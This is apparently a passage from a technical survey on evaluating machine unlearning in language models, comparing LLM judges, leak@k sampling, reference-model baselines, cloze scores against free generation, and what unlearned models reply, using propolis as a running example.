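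An LLM judge can grade each answer using the question, a reference answer and a list of what counts as knowledge. For propolis, the list might say that bees gather it from plants, that it is sticky, that they seal gaps with it, and what people call it. The evaluator should decide before grading how many of these facts an answer must contain to count as a leak. Judges are usually better at recognising full answers than partial ones. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) splits each reference answer into single facts, and its judge grades each fact as not disclosed, partly disclosed or fully disclosed. The judge matched a human on 81.8% of 192 facts. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.64 overall but 0.86 for full disclosure.

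Simpler verdicts give higher agreement. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) used a judge that marked answers only as correct or incorrect, and it agreed with one annotator on 98 of 100. That paper concerns the stored memories of AI agents, not a model's parameters. Even when overall agreement is good, a judge can make large errors where leaks are rare. *MLUBench* (2026) had GPT-4o and two doctoral students score ten groups of answers from a model that takes images and text. The scores never differed by more than 0.07, and the paper calls them highly consistent, but for one group GPT-4o's score was 0.070 and the students' was 0.010.

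Human graders can also miss things. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), human raters judged whether someone could infer a forgotten fact from a set of surviving ones. Where the LLM judge rated the forgotten fact as easier to infer than they did, the set often contained 50 to 100 facts, and the raters struggled to find every way to infer the answer. Similarly, a grader who has never kept bees could miss that gum from poplar buds is propolis. Human graders therefore need the same list as the judge and some knowledge of the subject.

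### Twelve methods on an "open" test

*LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve unlearning methods on WMDP's biology questions, using Llama-3 8B Instruct. One family of methods, which includes NPO, makes the forget-set text less probable. A second, which includes RMU, disrupts internal activations, and a third trains the model to refuse. The researchers scored each model by its multiple-choice accuracy and by an entailment check on the answers it generated.

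Models with the same accuracy could have very different entailment scores. NPO and RMU ended at 28% and 27% accuracy, close to guessing, and both chose the same wrong option on a question about virus research. When they had to write an answer, the NPO model repeated "@nate", while the RMU model wrote "it is not the way it is added by someone". Methods in NPO's family generally left the least knowledge by both measures. But NPO did much worse than RMU on unrelated tasks that require writing, such as following instructions and solving school mathematics problems.

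Multiple-choice tests appear to hide only part of this damage, although Fan and colleagues conclude that they hide it. In their results, NPO scored 46% and RMU 60% on MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam. Refusal training methods caused less forgetting than the others by multiple choice, but their results varied far more on written answers. The best of them, DPO, which trains the model to prefer a refusal to the real answer, performed about as well as the original model on the unrelated writing tasks.

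They also tested models after quantisation, which rounds the parameters to save memory. Rounding to four bits raised NPO's score for knowledge of the Harry Potter books from 2.1 to 30.3. It lowered RMU's from 24.4 to 8.2, but it also lowered RMU's score on material it should have kept, from 59.6 to 25.8, so general damage probably explains the apparent forgetting. NPO's accuracy on the WMDP questions stayed at 28%.

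The written test, Open-QA, was much less open than its name suggests. Each prompt showed the four options and began with two examples in the required form, such as "C. tiger". A model could succeed by copying out an option, so the test allows the same shortcuts as multiple choice, though it also requires the model to follow the format. It can reveal that a model no longer writes sensibly, but not what the model would write about a concept without being shown the answer.

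### Fluency and subject matter in *CRISP*

In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) had the model write freely instead of choosing from a set of answers. Their method uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activations into more interpretable features, to find features that are active mainly on the unwanted text. It then trains the model to suppress those features. To test this, they wrote 100 unfinished sentences for biosecurity and 100 for cybersecurity, such as "Antiviral medications work by blocking". Each model continued every sentence by greedy decoding for at most 50 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 then graded each continuation from 0 to 2 on fluency and, separately, on how clearly the intended concept appeared.

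The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. ELM is the method that Gandikota and colleagues proposed alongside their criteria for erasing a concept.

| Model | Biosecurity: fluency | Biosecurity: concept | Cybersecurity: fluency | Cybersecurity: concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.24 | 1.77 | 1.27 | 1.43 |
| ELM | 0.25 | 1.24 | 0.99 | 1.40 |
| RMU | 0.56 | 1.58 | 0.68 | 1.23 |
| CRISP | 0.77 | 1.58 | 1.14 | 1.49 |

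A high concept score is good here because the sentences are harmless and the researchers wanted the model to keep writing about infection or malware without the dangerous details. The test therefore measures whether a model can still discuss the subject. The researchers used multiple-choice questions to measure separately whether it had lost the hazardous knowledge. The sentences concern concepts that appear in the texts to be forgotten, so none of the concepts are held out.

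Grading concept and fluency separately was useful because a model can string together words about viruses without forming a sentence. On biosecurity, RMU and CRISP tie on concept but differ on fluency. Even the original model scored only 1.24 out of 2 for fluency. Greedy decoding often makes models repeat themselves, and the 50-token limit cuts off many answers mid-sentence, so the original model's score is a better point of comparison than the maximum.

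The test favours CRISP because Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the unfinished sentences, graded the continuations, and also wrote the 20 passages per domain that CRISP uses in training to keep the model coherent. Some differences are also too small to interpret. On cybersecurity with the smaller Gemma-2-2B, CRISP scored 0.81 for fluency and ELM scored 0.76, but with 100 sentences the standard error of that difference is about 0.08.

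### Why one answer is weak evidence

A greedy answer shows only one of the many texts a model could write. Suppose an unlearned model mentions propolis in 2% of its sampled answers to a prompt. The greedy answer will probably not mention it, and the model will pass. But someone can ask more than once:

probability of at least one leak in k samples = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.02 and k = 50, the chance of seeing at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 0.64, so finding none is weak evidence that the model has lost the fact. If 50 samples all lack the fact, the true leak rate could still be nearly 6%, at the 95% confidence limit.

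*Leak@$k$* turns this into a measure. For a grader that answers yes or no, leak@k is the probability that at least one of k answers reveals the fact, averaged over the questions. For a graded scale, it is the expected score of the most revealing answer. The researchers draw n answers to each question, usually 200, and count the c that leak. They then calculate how often a random group of k would include one:

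leak@k for one question = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If four of 200 answers leak, a random group of 50 includes at least one of them 69% of the time. This estimate uses all 200 answers, so it varies less than one based on a single draw of 50. Sampling is also fast for small models, and generating 200 answers to each of 400 TOFU questions took ten minutes.

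For a model unlearned with NPO, greedy decoding revealed the answer to 19% of the 400 questions. Sampling with temperature and top-p both at 1 revealed it 20.5% of the time on average. The decoding rule did affect individual questions, but the changes nearly cancelled out. Questions that had not leaked under greedy decoding now leaked in 10.7% of samples, and those that had leaked did so in only 62.4%.

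Repeated sampling raised the totals sharply. The table shows leak@k on the TOFU questions with a small Llama model, graded by entailment.

| Model | 1 sample | 16 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| Reference | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.288 | 0.602 |
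| RULE | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO that treats forgetting and retention as two linked optimisation problems. LoUK, another existing method, leaked less than half as often as BLUR-NPO with one sample but more often with 128. This can happen when one model leaks occasionally on many questions and another leaks consistently on a few. If every question leaks 5% of the time, nearly all will leak at least once in 128 samples. If 5% of the questions always leak and the rest never do, the share of questions that leak stays at 5% with any number of samples.

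### Lucky guesses and the reference model

The reference model "leaked" answers to 62% of the questions in 128 samples, although it had never seen them. It must have been guessing, or the grader must have accepted wrong answers. Most of the rise in leakage also occurs in this model, yet *Leak@$k$* takes the rise as evidence that unlearning only appears to make a model forget.

Some answers are easy to guess. A model that picks evenly among 20 genres will almost certainly name the right one within 128 attempts, while a model guessing a birth date from a 55-year span has less than a 1% chance in as many attempts. Details about TOFU's invented authors can also be predictable. Feng and colleagues trained a model on multiple-choice questions about some of these authors, and it became significantly better at questions about others it had never encountered. Answers about real news can be guessable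 too. One question in *Leak@$k$* is which number replaced 666 on a Polish bus route, and the reference model produced the correct answer, 669, within 64 samples.

Grading errors accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 128 harmless answers about 72% of the time. A judge that is accurate enough to grade single answers can therefore be useless for finding the worst of many answers.

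Running the reference model through the same prompts, samples and grader corrects for much of this, because it makes the same lucky guesses and gives the judge similar chances to err:

excess leakage = leak@k of the unlearned model − leak@k of the reference model

By this measure, NPO leaked 4 percentage points more than the reference with one sample and 12 points more with 128. BLUR-NPO leaked less than the reference throughout. A model can leak less than the reference on average and still have kept particular facts, so the two should also be compared question by question. If a fact appears in 12 of 200 answers from the unlearned model and in none from the reference, the unlearned model is probably not guessing.

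RULE, the paper's own method, repeatedly samples the model's answers, adds the leaking answers to the forget set, and trains again. With 128 samples it scores 0.041, but the appropriate target is 0.622 rather than zero, because a model that had never heard of these authors would score 0.622. RULE has therefore taught the model to avoid correct answers that an ignorant model would often guess. The model may still hold the facts but avoid stating them, or it may have stopped making plausible guesses altogether. The training also used the forget-set questions that supply the test, so the result doesn't show whether the model has lost held-out concepts.

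Without a reference model, the evaluator can still reduce false alarms from lucky guesses by requiring two details in the same answer. Suppose that, by chance, 5% of answers from a model without this knowledge identify the glue in a hive as plant resin, and 10% mention that bees use it to seal gaps. If the first detail alone counts as a leak, the evaluator has a 92% chance of wrongly flagging the model within 50 samples. Requiring both details lowers that chance to 22% if the guesses are independent, and by less if one makes the other more likely.

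## Why cloze scores and free generation disagree

An evaluator may find that a model gives "propolis" a high cloze score but never mentions it in its written answers, or the reverse. Both measurements can be accurate, because they estimate different probabilities. Free generation estimates how often the model's replies state the fact in any form:

share of replies that state the fact = sum of P(text | question) over every text that states it

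A cloze score tends to be lower than this sum because it covers only the wording the evaluator chose. But it can be much higher if the prompt is an unfinished sentence, because the evaluator has then already written the start of the reply.

In the table below, "high" means clearly above the reference model's result on the same prompts, and "low" means close to it. Without a reference model, the evaluator has to estimate how often a model with no knowledge of the topic would guess right. A relative cloze score can be high when the absolute score is low, so the evaluator should choose which to use before testing.

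| Cloze score | Free generation | Possible causes | What the evaluator can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | States the fact | The model kept the knowledge | Unlearning failed for this fact |
| High | Doesn't state it | Refusals, evasive answers, too few samples, a grader that misses paraphrases | The knowledge probably remains, and the model seldom shows it |
| Low | States the fact | A different wording, or a longer route to the answer | The knowledge remains, and the cloze prompt missed it |
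| Low | Doesn't state it | Lost knowledge, suppression that affects both tests, general damage | Very little without further tests |

Only the last row matches what a model without the knowledge would do.

### Both high

The results are easiest to interpret when a model scores high on both cloze and free generation for propolis but low on both for the concepts in the forget set. In that case, forgetting has not spread to propolis.

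The two results are not independent confirmation if both prompts give away the same clue.

### High cloze score, clean generation

The numbers in this example are invented. After training, a model opens with a refusal in 95% of its replies to questions about propolis. In the other 5%, it answers correctly 60% of the time.

share of replies that state the answer = 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03

The cloze prompt "Honeybees seal the cracks in their hive with a sticky resin, and beekeepers call this resin" puts the model past the point in a reply where it would have refused. If training changed only how replies begin, the model may still give "propolis" a probability of 0.60 here. It would then have a cloze score of 0.60 even though it reveals the fact in 3% of its free replies.

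Ten sampled replies would contain no leak at all 74% of the time.

The result also depends on where the cloze prompt stops. If the evaluator instead scores the answer directly after the question, where the model could refuse, the answer's probability falls to about 0.03. Correcting for length can hide such a low probability, as the *Paenibacillus larvae* example showed. A paper that reports a cloze score therefore needs to give the exact prompt as well as the formula.

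An evaluator who suspects refusals can grade only the replies without one. In the example, 60% of those replies state the fact. But 200 samples would yield only about ten of them, so starting the reply with a neutral opening such as "The substance is called" and letting the model continue is more efficient. If the model then names propolis much more often than a reference model given the same opening, it still has the knowledge and the refusals were hiding it.

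Refusals can also look like forgetting that has spread to held-out concepts. A model trained to refuse questions about hives and smokers may refuse everything that sounds like beekeeping, including questions about a held-out concept such as propolis. Its written answers would then show no knowledge of propolis, even though training had never weakened that knowledge. A cloze prompt that starts after the point where the model would refuse can show that the knowledge is still there.

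Free generation can also miss knowledge when the model doesn't refuse but rarely starts the right answer. *Leak@$k$* examined 500 sampled replies to a question about the price of a driving test in Northern Ireland, £45.50, which an unlearned model was supposed to have lost. In the two replies that leaked the price, the first digit after the pound sign had an average probability of 0.18, the second 0.64 and the last 0.86. A prompt that supplies the first digit would therefore produce a much higher score than one that stops before it. Two replies are too few to show how common this effect is, and choosing replies because they leaked favours high probabilities, so the example is only an illustration.

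### Refusal training and the form of the question

*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) measures how far forgetting depends on the form of a question. Its benchmark, ORT, covers 200 famous people and uses four formats: ordinary questions, sentences with a blank, multiple-choice questions, and questions that the model must answer one character at a time. The multiple-choice questions cover the same knowledge as the blanks, and the character-by-character questions cover the same knowledge as the ordinary ones.

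Refusal tuning and DPO train on questions, whereas gradient ascent and NPO train on ordinary text about the person. For each method, the table shows the percentage fall in the probability that Llama-3-8B assigns to the right answer, with the fall on the retain set in brackets.

| Method | Ordinary question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal tuning | 58 (48) | 34 (29) | 6 (5) | 19 (14) |
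| DPO | 49 (33) | 27 (20) | 4 (1) | 12 (6) |
| Gradient ascent | 42 (8) | 49 (21) | 20 (8) | 15 (4) |
| NPO | 47 (6) | 53 (21) | 20 (7) | 17 (5) |
| ROCR | 71 (3) | 60 (8) | 25 (3) | 29 (2) |

Refusal tuning has its largest effect on ordinary questions, which most resemble its training data, and almost none on multiple choice. The figures in brackets suggest that the model forgot little, though Ye and colleagues interpret the difference as forgetting that failed to transfer between tasks. Subtracting the fall on the retain set leaves a drop of 10 percentage points on ordinary questions, 5 on blanks and less than 1 on multiple choice. The model had mostly learned to refuse questions, whoever they were about, and the researchers saw it refuse unrelated ones.

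The general benchmarks show the same pattern. Refusal tuning and DPO had little effect on two multiple-choice tests but clearly lowered scores on TriviaQA, where the model has to write the answer itself.

Gradient ascent and NPO have a more specific effect, which also shrinks when the form of the answer changes. Gradient ascent lowered the probability of answers written normally by 42%, but only by 15% when the same answers were spelled out letter by letter. The researchers suggest that training had suppressed the particular tokens in the forget set. "Propolis" and "p-r-o-p-o-l-i-s" use different tokens, so a model can become less likely to produce the first and still be able to produce the second.

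The pattern is less clear on Mistral-7B. NPO lowered the probability of spelled-out answers by 80% for the target people but also by 72% on the retain set, so most of the apparent forgetting was damage to the model's ability to spell out answers.

ROCR, the paper's own method, edits a layer of the model so that the target person's name leads to someone else's internal representation. When asked about Stephen King, the model might answer with facts about Donald Trump. ROCR does better than the other methods on Llama in every format, although its effect ranges from 25% to 71%. Because the edit depends on the name, questions that describe King without naming him would be a harder test.

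ORT scores every format by the probability of a known answer, so it shows that likelihood scores can disagree with one another but doesn't compare cloze scores with free generation. An earlier example is *Towards Robust Evaluation of Unlearning in LLMs via Data Transformations* (2024), in which Joshi, Saha and colleagues extended TOFU to five question formats and concluded that reliable evaluation needs a variety of formats.

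### Low cloze score, revealing generation

A model can stop producing the expected wording and start producing a paraphrase. Suppose a model is asked what bees use to seal their hive, and its replies have these invented probabilities:

| Reply | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence the evaluator scores | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Other sentences that name propolis | 0.20 | 0.75 |
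| Replies that do not state the fact | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The scored sentence has become 14 times less likely, but the share of replies that state the fact has fallen only from 90% to 80%.

*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* describes a case like this on TOFU. The question was which language an invented author usually writes in. Before unlearning, a small Llama model's answer was that she writes in English "to reach a global audience". After unlearning with NPO, the score for that answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06 and its word overlap from 1.00 to 0.20, but the model's new answer was "She mainly writes in English."

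The paper attributes the disagreement to the squeezing effect. A model's probabilities must add up to 1, so when training makes one reply less likely, others must become more likely. The paper conjectures that the probability moves mainly to replies that were already likely, and that many of these are rewordings of the original.

Probabilities must add up to 1 wherever the lost probability goes, so this rule alone can't explain why a paraphrase takes over. In the same paper, a model trained with gradient ascent repeated the word "always" when asked about the professions of an author's parents, and its scores for probability, word overlap and truth ratio were all about zero. Whether a paraphrase takes over must therefore depend on the training method and how much it changes the model.

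"English" could also be a lucky guess, so an unusual detail in a paraphrase would be better evidence of remaining knowledge.

The proposed remedy is to train against the model's own likely replies as well as the original answer. One version lowers the probability of individual tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and the other samples whole replies and adds them to the forget set. The second works much like RULE. Either version can make more wordings of the fact unlikely without removing the fact from the model.

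A longer reply can also reach the fact because the model's own earlier words provide a clue that the cloze prompt lacked. In another invented case, a model gives "propolis" a probability of only 0.02 directly after a question about hive sealants. When asked to explain why frames stick together, it mentions tree resin in 40% of its replies, and half of those replies go on to name propolis. The fact therefore appears in at least 20% of the longer replies.

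In an example from *Leak@$k$*, a model unlearned with RMU chose the wrong option on a WMDP question about a virus, but the paper counts its written explanation as a leak. The explanation named one of the two items in the correct option and one from the wrong option. The model could have partly known the answer, or it could have included the correct item by chance.

### A likelihood test labelled "free-form generation"

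Readers need to check what a paper means by "generation". In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) wrote 50 open-ended questions about claims from computer science papers and made the OLMo model unlearn the claims. They label the results "free-form generation", but they report only the probability the model assigned to the target answers, and nobody graded any text it wrote.

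The average negative log-likelihood rose from 1.39 to 2.59. If this is an average per token, as its size suggests, the typical probability of each token fell from about 0.25 to 0.075. Paul and colleagues argue that exact matching and word overlap are poor measures for open questions because a correct answer can take many forms. The same objection applies to the likelihood of one target answer, since the score could also worsen if the model had shifted to a paraphrase. General damage to the model could produce these figures too, and it can't be ruled out because the experiment has no reported likelihood scores for control questions.

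The result shows that one set of answers became less likely after open questions. It doesn't support the paper's suggestion that unlearning also affects free-form generation.

### Both low

A model that has lost a fact should score low on both measures, but so will a model that can no longer write. In the paired tests in *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), gradient ascent and GradDiff made the right answers extremely improbable, and all the text the models wrote was empty, very short or highly repetitive. The questions had harmless answers that the models should have kept, so the result was clearly a failure. If the questions had been about the forget set, the same result would have looked like perfect forgetting on both measures.

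Unrelated control questions reveal damage this widespread. They can miss damage that appears only when a prompt mentions the target topic. Ling and colleagues tested for this by placing a WMDP question and its answer before a question from MMLU, a general exam. The second question was harmless, and its answer had not changed. The table gives accuracy for Zephyr-7B:

| Model | MMLU question alone | After a WMDP question |
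|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.1% | 55.9% |
| RMU | 56.5% | 29.5% |
| RMU-LAT | 57.5% | 24.5% |
| RA² | 56.6% | 42.2% |

RMU-LAT combines RMU with training against disturbances to the model's internal activations. RA², the paper's own method, moves the activations for forget-set text towards those the model produces for nearby ordinary text, instead of just pushing them away.

RMU and RMU-LAT seem to leave the model almost intact if MMLU is the only test. After a WMDP question, however, both models answer at or near the level of guessing. The same thing happens in written answers. The RMU model correctly answered "chlorophyll" when asked which pigment makes plants green, but it wrote "This is a saaaa" when a preface said that the question appeared in a biosecurity review.

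This kind of damage closely resembles successful unlearning because the model does well on distant subjects, assigns low probabilities to correct answers about the topic, and produces no correct information about it in free generation. An evaluator can test for the damage by putting a paragraph about hive inspections before a question on the boiling point of water. If the model gets that question wrong, its failure on propolis may be due to trouble with any text about bees.

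A low score may also fail to distinguish a model that answers "I don't know" from one that writes gibberish. In the five-option test from *Leak@$k$*, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 94.2% of the time, but in free generation it often wrote gibberish or replaced words with rows of asterisks.

The test compared the likelihood of supplied sentences and did not require the model to write any. NPO had made text about biology improbable, so an ordinary apology could rank first among them and still be an unlikely reply. The published percentages also do not show whether the right answer still ranked above the three wrong ones, because they report how often each letter was chosen, not how often the choice was correct.

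If the model writes normally and can answer questions on neighbouring topics and harmless questions near the topic itself, general damage is an unlikely explanation. The knowledge may still be suppressed, because training may have made the model less likely to produce the expected wording, its paraphrases and the text that leads to them. The evaluator therefore still needs the retraining test.

### Comparing results fact by fact

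Two measures can have similar averages and disagree about most of the facts. Suppose 40 of 100 facts survive by cloze score and 40 survive in free generation. If these are the same 40 facts, the other 60 are candidates for real forgetting, but if the two sets do not overlap, only 20 are. The evaluator should therefore place each fact in the four-way table separately and publish the counts.

The averages in *RA²* show how much a summary can conceal. Its paired test used 500 examples of each of two tasks. In one, the researchers replaced a wrong option in an MMLU question with a term from the forgotten topic. In the other, a WMDP question came first. They measured the log-likelihood of the correct option and the word overlap between the model's written answer and that option:

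| Model | Log-likelihood: altered option | Log-likelihood: after WMDP | Overlap: altered option | Overlap: after WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −3.52 | −10.99 | 15.00 | 27.91 |
| RMU | −8.30 | −14.72 | 15.25 | 18.13 |
| RMU-LAT | −39.81 | −95.42 | 9.87 | 5.48 |
| RA² | −8.17 | −11.00 | 16.24 | 20.99 |

After a WMDP question, RA² gives the correct options almost the same average likelihood as the original model, but the overlap of its written answers falls by a quarter. With an altered option, RMU makes the correct answers about 120 times less likely on average, but the overlap doesn't fall at all. Someone who used only one of these measures could conclude that nothing had changed.

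The RMU model's written answers had changed a good deal. Their overlap with the original model's answers was only 49 out of 100, although their overlap with the correct options was about the same as before. Some answers may have improved while others got worse, or the two models may have been wrong in different ways.

The overlap scores are also a weak measure of these models' knowledge. The original model chose the correct option for 61% of the altered questions in the main test, but its written answers had an overlap score of only 15. The scored text also included the option's letter, so the likelihoods are closer to multiple-choice scores than to cloze scores. The tables are good evidence that likelihood and writing can change separately, but they don't show how often the two would give different results for a held-out concept.

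Formats are harder to compare when their chance levels differ. A model without the relevant knowledge may give the word "propolis" a probability near zero, but will still give the right letter in a four-option question a probability of about 0.25. The reported fall for gradient ascent on ORT's multiple-choice questions is 20%. If those questions have four options, gradient ascent removed about 31% of the model's advantage over chance, which is closer to its effect on ordinary questions. The same correction raises the figure for refusal tuning only from 6% to 9%.

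True/false questions have a further problem: when the probability of "True" falls, that of "False" usually rises. Paul and colleagues found the most forgetting on true/false questions and on questions about whether a reason explains an assertion. In two of their examples, models trained by all five methods answered "False" to a true statement. These models may have learned to reverse their answers, in which case the fact is still easy to recover. Reversal can't be the whole explanation, since the fill-in questions also offered two choices and changed less.

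Other evidence suggests that the two kinds of measurement usually agree. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) found a strong correlation between the accuracy of models' output and accuracy calculated from their token probabilities. They concluded that changes in answer format are unlikely to hide knowledge in unlearned models. However, a correlation across models can be strong even if one unlearning method consistently departs from it, and refusal training is the most likely exception. Cloze scores take little compute, so evaluators can use them to screen many concepts, then sample written answers for all the concepts that score low and some that score high.

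## What an unlearned model should say when asked

Users will still ask about propolis after a model has lost the topic, and the model has to reply. Suppose someone asks: "Something brown and sticky is holding down the lid of my hive. What is it, and where did the bees get it?" Here are six invented replies that don't give the answer.

| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Plain "I don't know" | I don't know what that substance is or where bees would get it. |
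| Policy refusal | I'm not able to help with questions about beekeeping. |
| Generic continuation | Lids can stick for many reasons, and the cause often depends on the weather and the age of the box. |
| Confident falsehood | That is dried honey. You can scrape it off and eat it. |
| Change of subject | To open a stuck paint tin, slide a flat screwdriver under the rim and lever it up a little at a time. |
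| Gibberish | lid lid the brown of in lid answer lid lid |

None of these six replies mentions propolis or resin, so a grader who only looks for leaks would pass them all. But a user who reads "I don't know" will look elsewhere, while one who believes the reply about dried honey may eat propolis, which causes allergic reactions in some people. That reply even counts as a coherent failure, meaning a fluent, relevant response that does not contain the lost knowledge, so a developer who wants to rule it out has to require truthfulness as well.

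### Replying as a reference model would

If unlearning means behaving like a model that never saw the topic, an unlearned model should reply as that reference model would, and nobody has to choose a preferred reply. This standard is hard to satisfy with a trick, because a model that always refuses or always writes nonsense will differ from a reference model that sometimes guesses. A reply that matches the reference also doesn't reveal that anything was removed.

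A model that never learned a topic will often make up an answer when asked about it. The reference models trained without some of TOFU's fictional authors guessed that one author's father was a videographer, and a model that had never read about bees might well call propolis dried honey. The answer also depends on the rest of the model's training. A model trained only to continue text will probably guess, while a chat model trained to admit ignorance may answer "I don't know."

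Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, derive a particular reply from this standard. They require the unlearned model to be as uncertain about an answer as a model trained without the fact, and measure uncertainty by entropy:

entropy = −sum over possible answers of P(answer) × ln P(answer)

Entropy is zero when the model is certain of one answer and highest when all answers are equally likely. They argue that a good chat model this uncertain will say it has no information, so refusal is a sign of real unlearning. They contrast this with obfuscation, which trains the model on false alternatives. This moves probability from the right answer to a few wrong ones but leaves the fact in the model, so obfuscation is a form of suppression. An obfuscated model typically gives a false answer with confidence.

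*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* tests an obfuscation method and an unlearning method on ten people from Wikipedia, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The obfuscation method, WHP+, is a successor to the method from *Who's Harry Potter?* and trains the model on passages about other people with the target's name swapped in. The unlearning method, DF-MCQ, which the paper introduces, generates 300–400 multiple-choice questions about each person and trains the model to give every option the same probability.

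| Model | Refused open questions | Correct choice among five options | Entropy over the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 74.3% | 0.18 |
| WHP+ | 9.2% | 36.7% | 1.10 |
| DF-MCQ | 92.7% | 18.9% | 1.61 |

A model that guesses at random among five options would score 20%, with an entropy of 1.61. When asked where the Renaissance historian Benedetto Varchi was born, the WHP+ model answered New York City, while the DF-MCQ model replied that it couldn't find any information on him. A model unlearned with NPO never refused.

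Sun and colleagues adjusted DF-MCQ's learning rate until the model, when asked to write about the target person, replied that it had no information. The 92.7% therefore partly reflects this tuning, even though the method trains only on the letters of the options and never on the text of a refusal. DF-MCQ also trains the model to produce the flat entropy, on the same kind of question used to measure it.

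By the paper's own definition, DF-MCQ may even go too far. Someone who has never heard of Wilhelm Wattenbach can still guess from the name that he was born in a German-speaking country. A reference model would probably make such guesses too, so its entropy should be somewhat below the maximum. But the DF-MCQ model reached the maximum for all five pairs of people.

The multiple-choice results support the claim that obfuscation leaves facts in the model, but unevenly. WHP+ cut accuracy from 100% to 18% for one pair of people and raised it from 49% to 72% for another.

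The yes/no questions are weaker evidence. The WHP+ model answered "yes" to every question about the target people, whether the suggested answer was true or false. Sun and colleagues count this as 100% accuracy on the true answers, but the model's answers don't distinguish true from false. When the prompt forced the DF-MCQ model to choose, it agreed with 78% of the true answers and 58–66% of the false ones. There were only 23 true answers, so this gap could be due to chance.

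Sun and colleagues accept that there is no clear boundary between obfuscation and unlearning. If a developer trained a model on enough different falsehoods about where Varchi was born, no single one would stand out, and the model would be as uncertain as if it had lost the fact.

A more practical objection to teaching falsehoods is that they can spread. Wattenbach was born in Rantzau, in northern Germany, and the developer wants the model to keep its knowledge of the place. After WHP+ training, the model described Rantzau as a small village in New York State.

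### Fluent text about something else

Another option is to require only that the model write fluent text when a prompt touches the lost topic. Gandikota and colleagues call this property seamlessness. In their method, ELM, the target is coherent text that the model itself would not classify as showing knowledge of the concept.

To compute the target, ELM runs the original model on a text from the topic with two different introductions, one attributing the text to an expert and the other to a novice with no knowledge of the subject. It then adjusts the probability of each next token:

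new probability ∝ original probability × (probability under "novice" / probability under "expert")^η

The setting η controls how strong the change is. In the invented example below, η is 1 and a sentence stops just before the name of the substance that holds down the lid.

| Next word | Original | As a novice | As an expert | New target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| propolis | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
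| glue | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| anything else | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.57 |

ELM trains the model towards the last column. Gradient ascent only lowers the probability of "propolis" and doesn't control what replaces it, whereas ELM raises the probability of words a novice would use. For smaller models, the researchers also generate whole passages from the adjusted probabilities and train on them, because adjusting single tokens can still produce incoherent text.

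A novice may give a wrong answer, such as "glue". ELM's target is the model's imitation of an uninformed writer, so a model can match it perfectly and still mislead people.

Gandikota and colleagues measure fluency by calculating the perplexity of the generated text under a different language model. Perplexity is lower when the text is more predictable. One of the methods they compare with ELM is RepNoise, which combines gradient ascent with noise in the model's internal representations.

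| Model | Original | RMU | RepNoise | ELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 6.0 | 24.8 | 25.0 | 10.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.1 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 7.4 |

They conclude that ELM writes more fluently than its rivals. That holds on Zephyr, but RMU has a lower perplexity on both Llama models, and on Llama-3-8B all three methods score better than the original model. Unlearning probably didn't improve the model's prose. More likely, some of the output is repetitive, which lowers perplexity because repetitive text is easy to predict. In the *CRISP* experiments, where a language model graded the text directly, ELM had the lowest fluency on biosecurity of all the methods tested, although that test favoured CRISP. Perplexity can detect random strings of words, but it can miss repetition, so it can't replace reading the replies.

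A stricter form of seamlessness would also require that the reply not reveal the erasure. The case for this requirement is strongest when someone is looking for the gap. If a model writes ordinary prose about most viruses but gives awkward or apologetic replies about a few, a reader can work out which ones the developer considered dangerous. Likewise, a peculiar reply to one private person's name suggests that this person asked for removal. Perplexity does not measure whether replies reveal the erasure, but an evaluator could test this by asking people to distinguish the unlearned model's replies from a reference model's.

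The drawback for ordinary users is that they get no warning when they ask about a topic the model has lost. The generic reply about lids and weather is fluent, so a beekeeper may read it twice before noticing that it contains no answer.

### A legible refusal

Peleg and colleagues argue that an unlearned model should refuse in clear language, mainly because methods that only make the right answer less likely give the developer no control over what replaces it. When they asked about Britney Spears's conservatorship, two of their unlearned models responded with damaging falsehoods about her. A developer who unlearns such a topic to protect someone's privacy could end up with a model that defames that person.

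Most of the uncontrolled output was unreadable. After the small Llama model had unlearned SUITE's four topics one after another, a language model labelled each of its replies to the forget questions as gibberish or not.

| Method | Gibberish rate | Facts still known | General quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4% | 95% | – |
| GradDiff | 84.1% | 38% | 47.4 |
| PDU | 79.6% | 33% | 47.5 |
| JensUn | 77.2% | 14% | 38.1 |
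| NPO | 25.3% | 29% | 37.5 |
| JensUn++ | 0.0% | 3% | 48.5 |

The gibberish rate is an average over all replies, whereas a fact counts as known if a single reply reveals it. General quality is measured by comparing the unlearned model's answers to 100 ordinary instructions with the original model's answers, and a score of 50 would mean the two are equally good.

The language model's gibberish labels are reliable. Fourteen people, who were told to ignore whether an answer was correct, checked a sample and disagreed with the model's label on only 4 of 278 replies.

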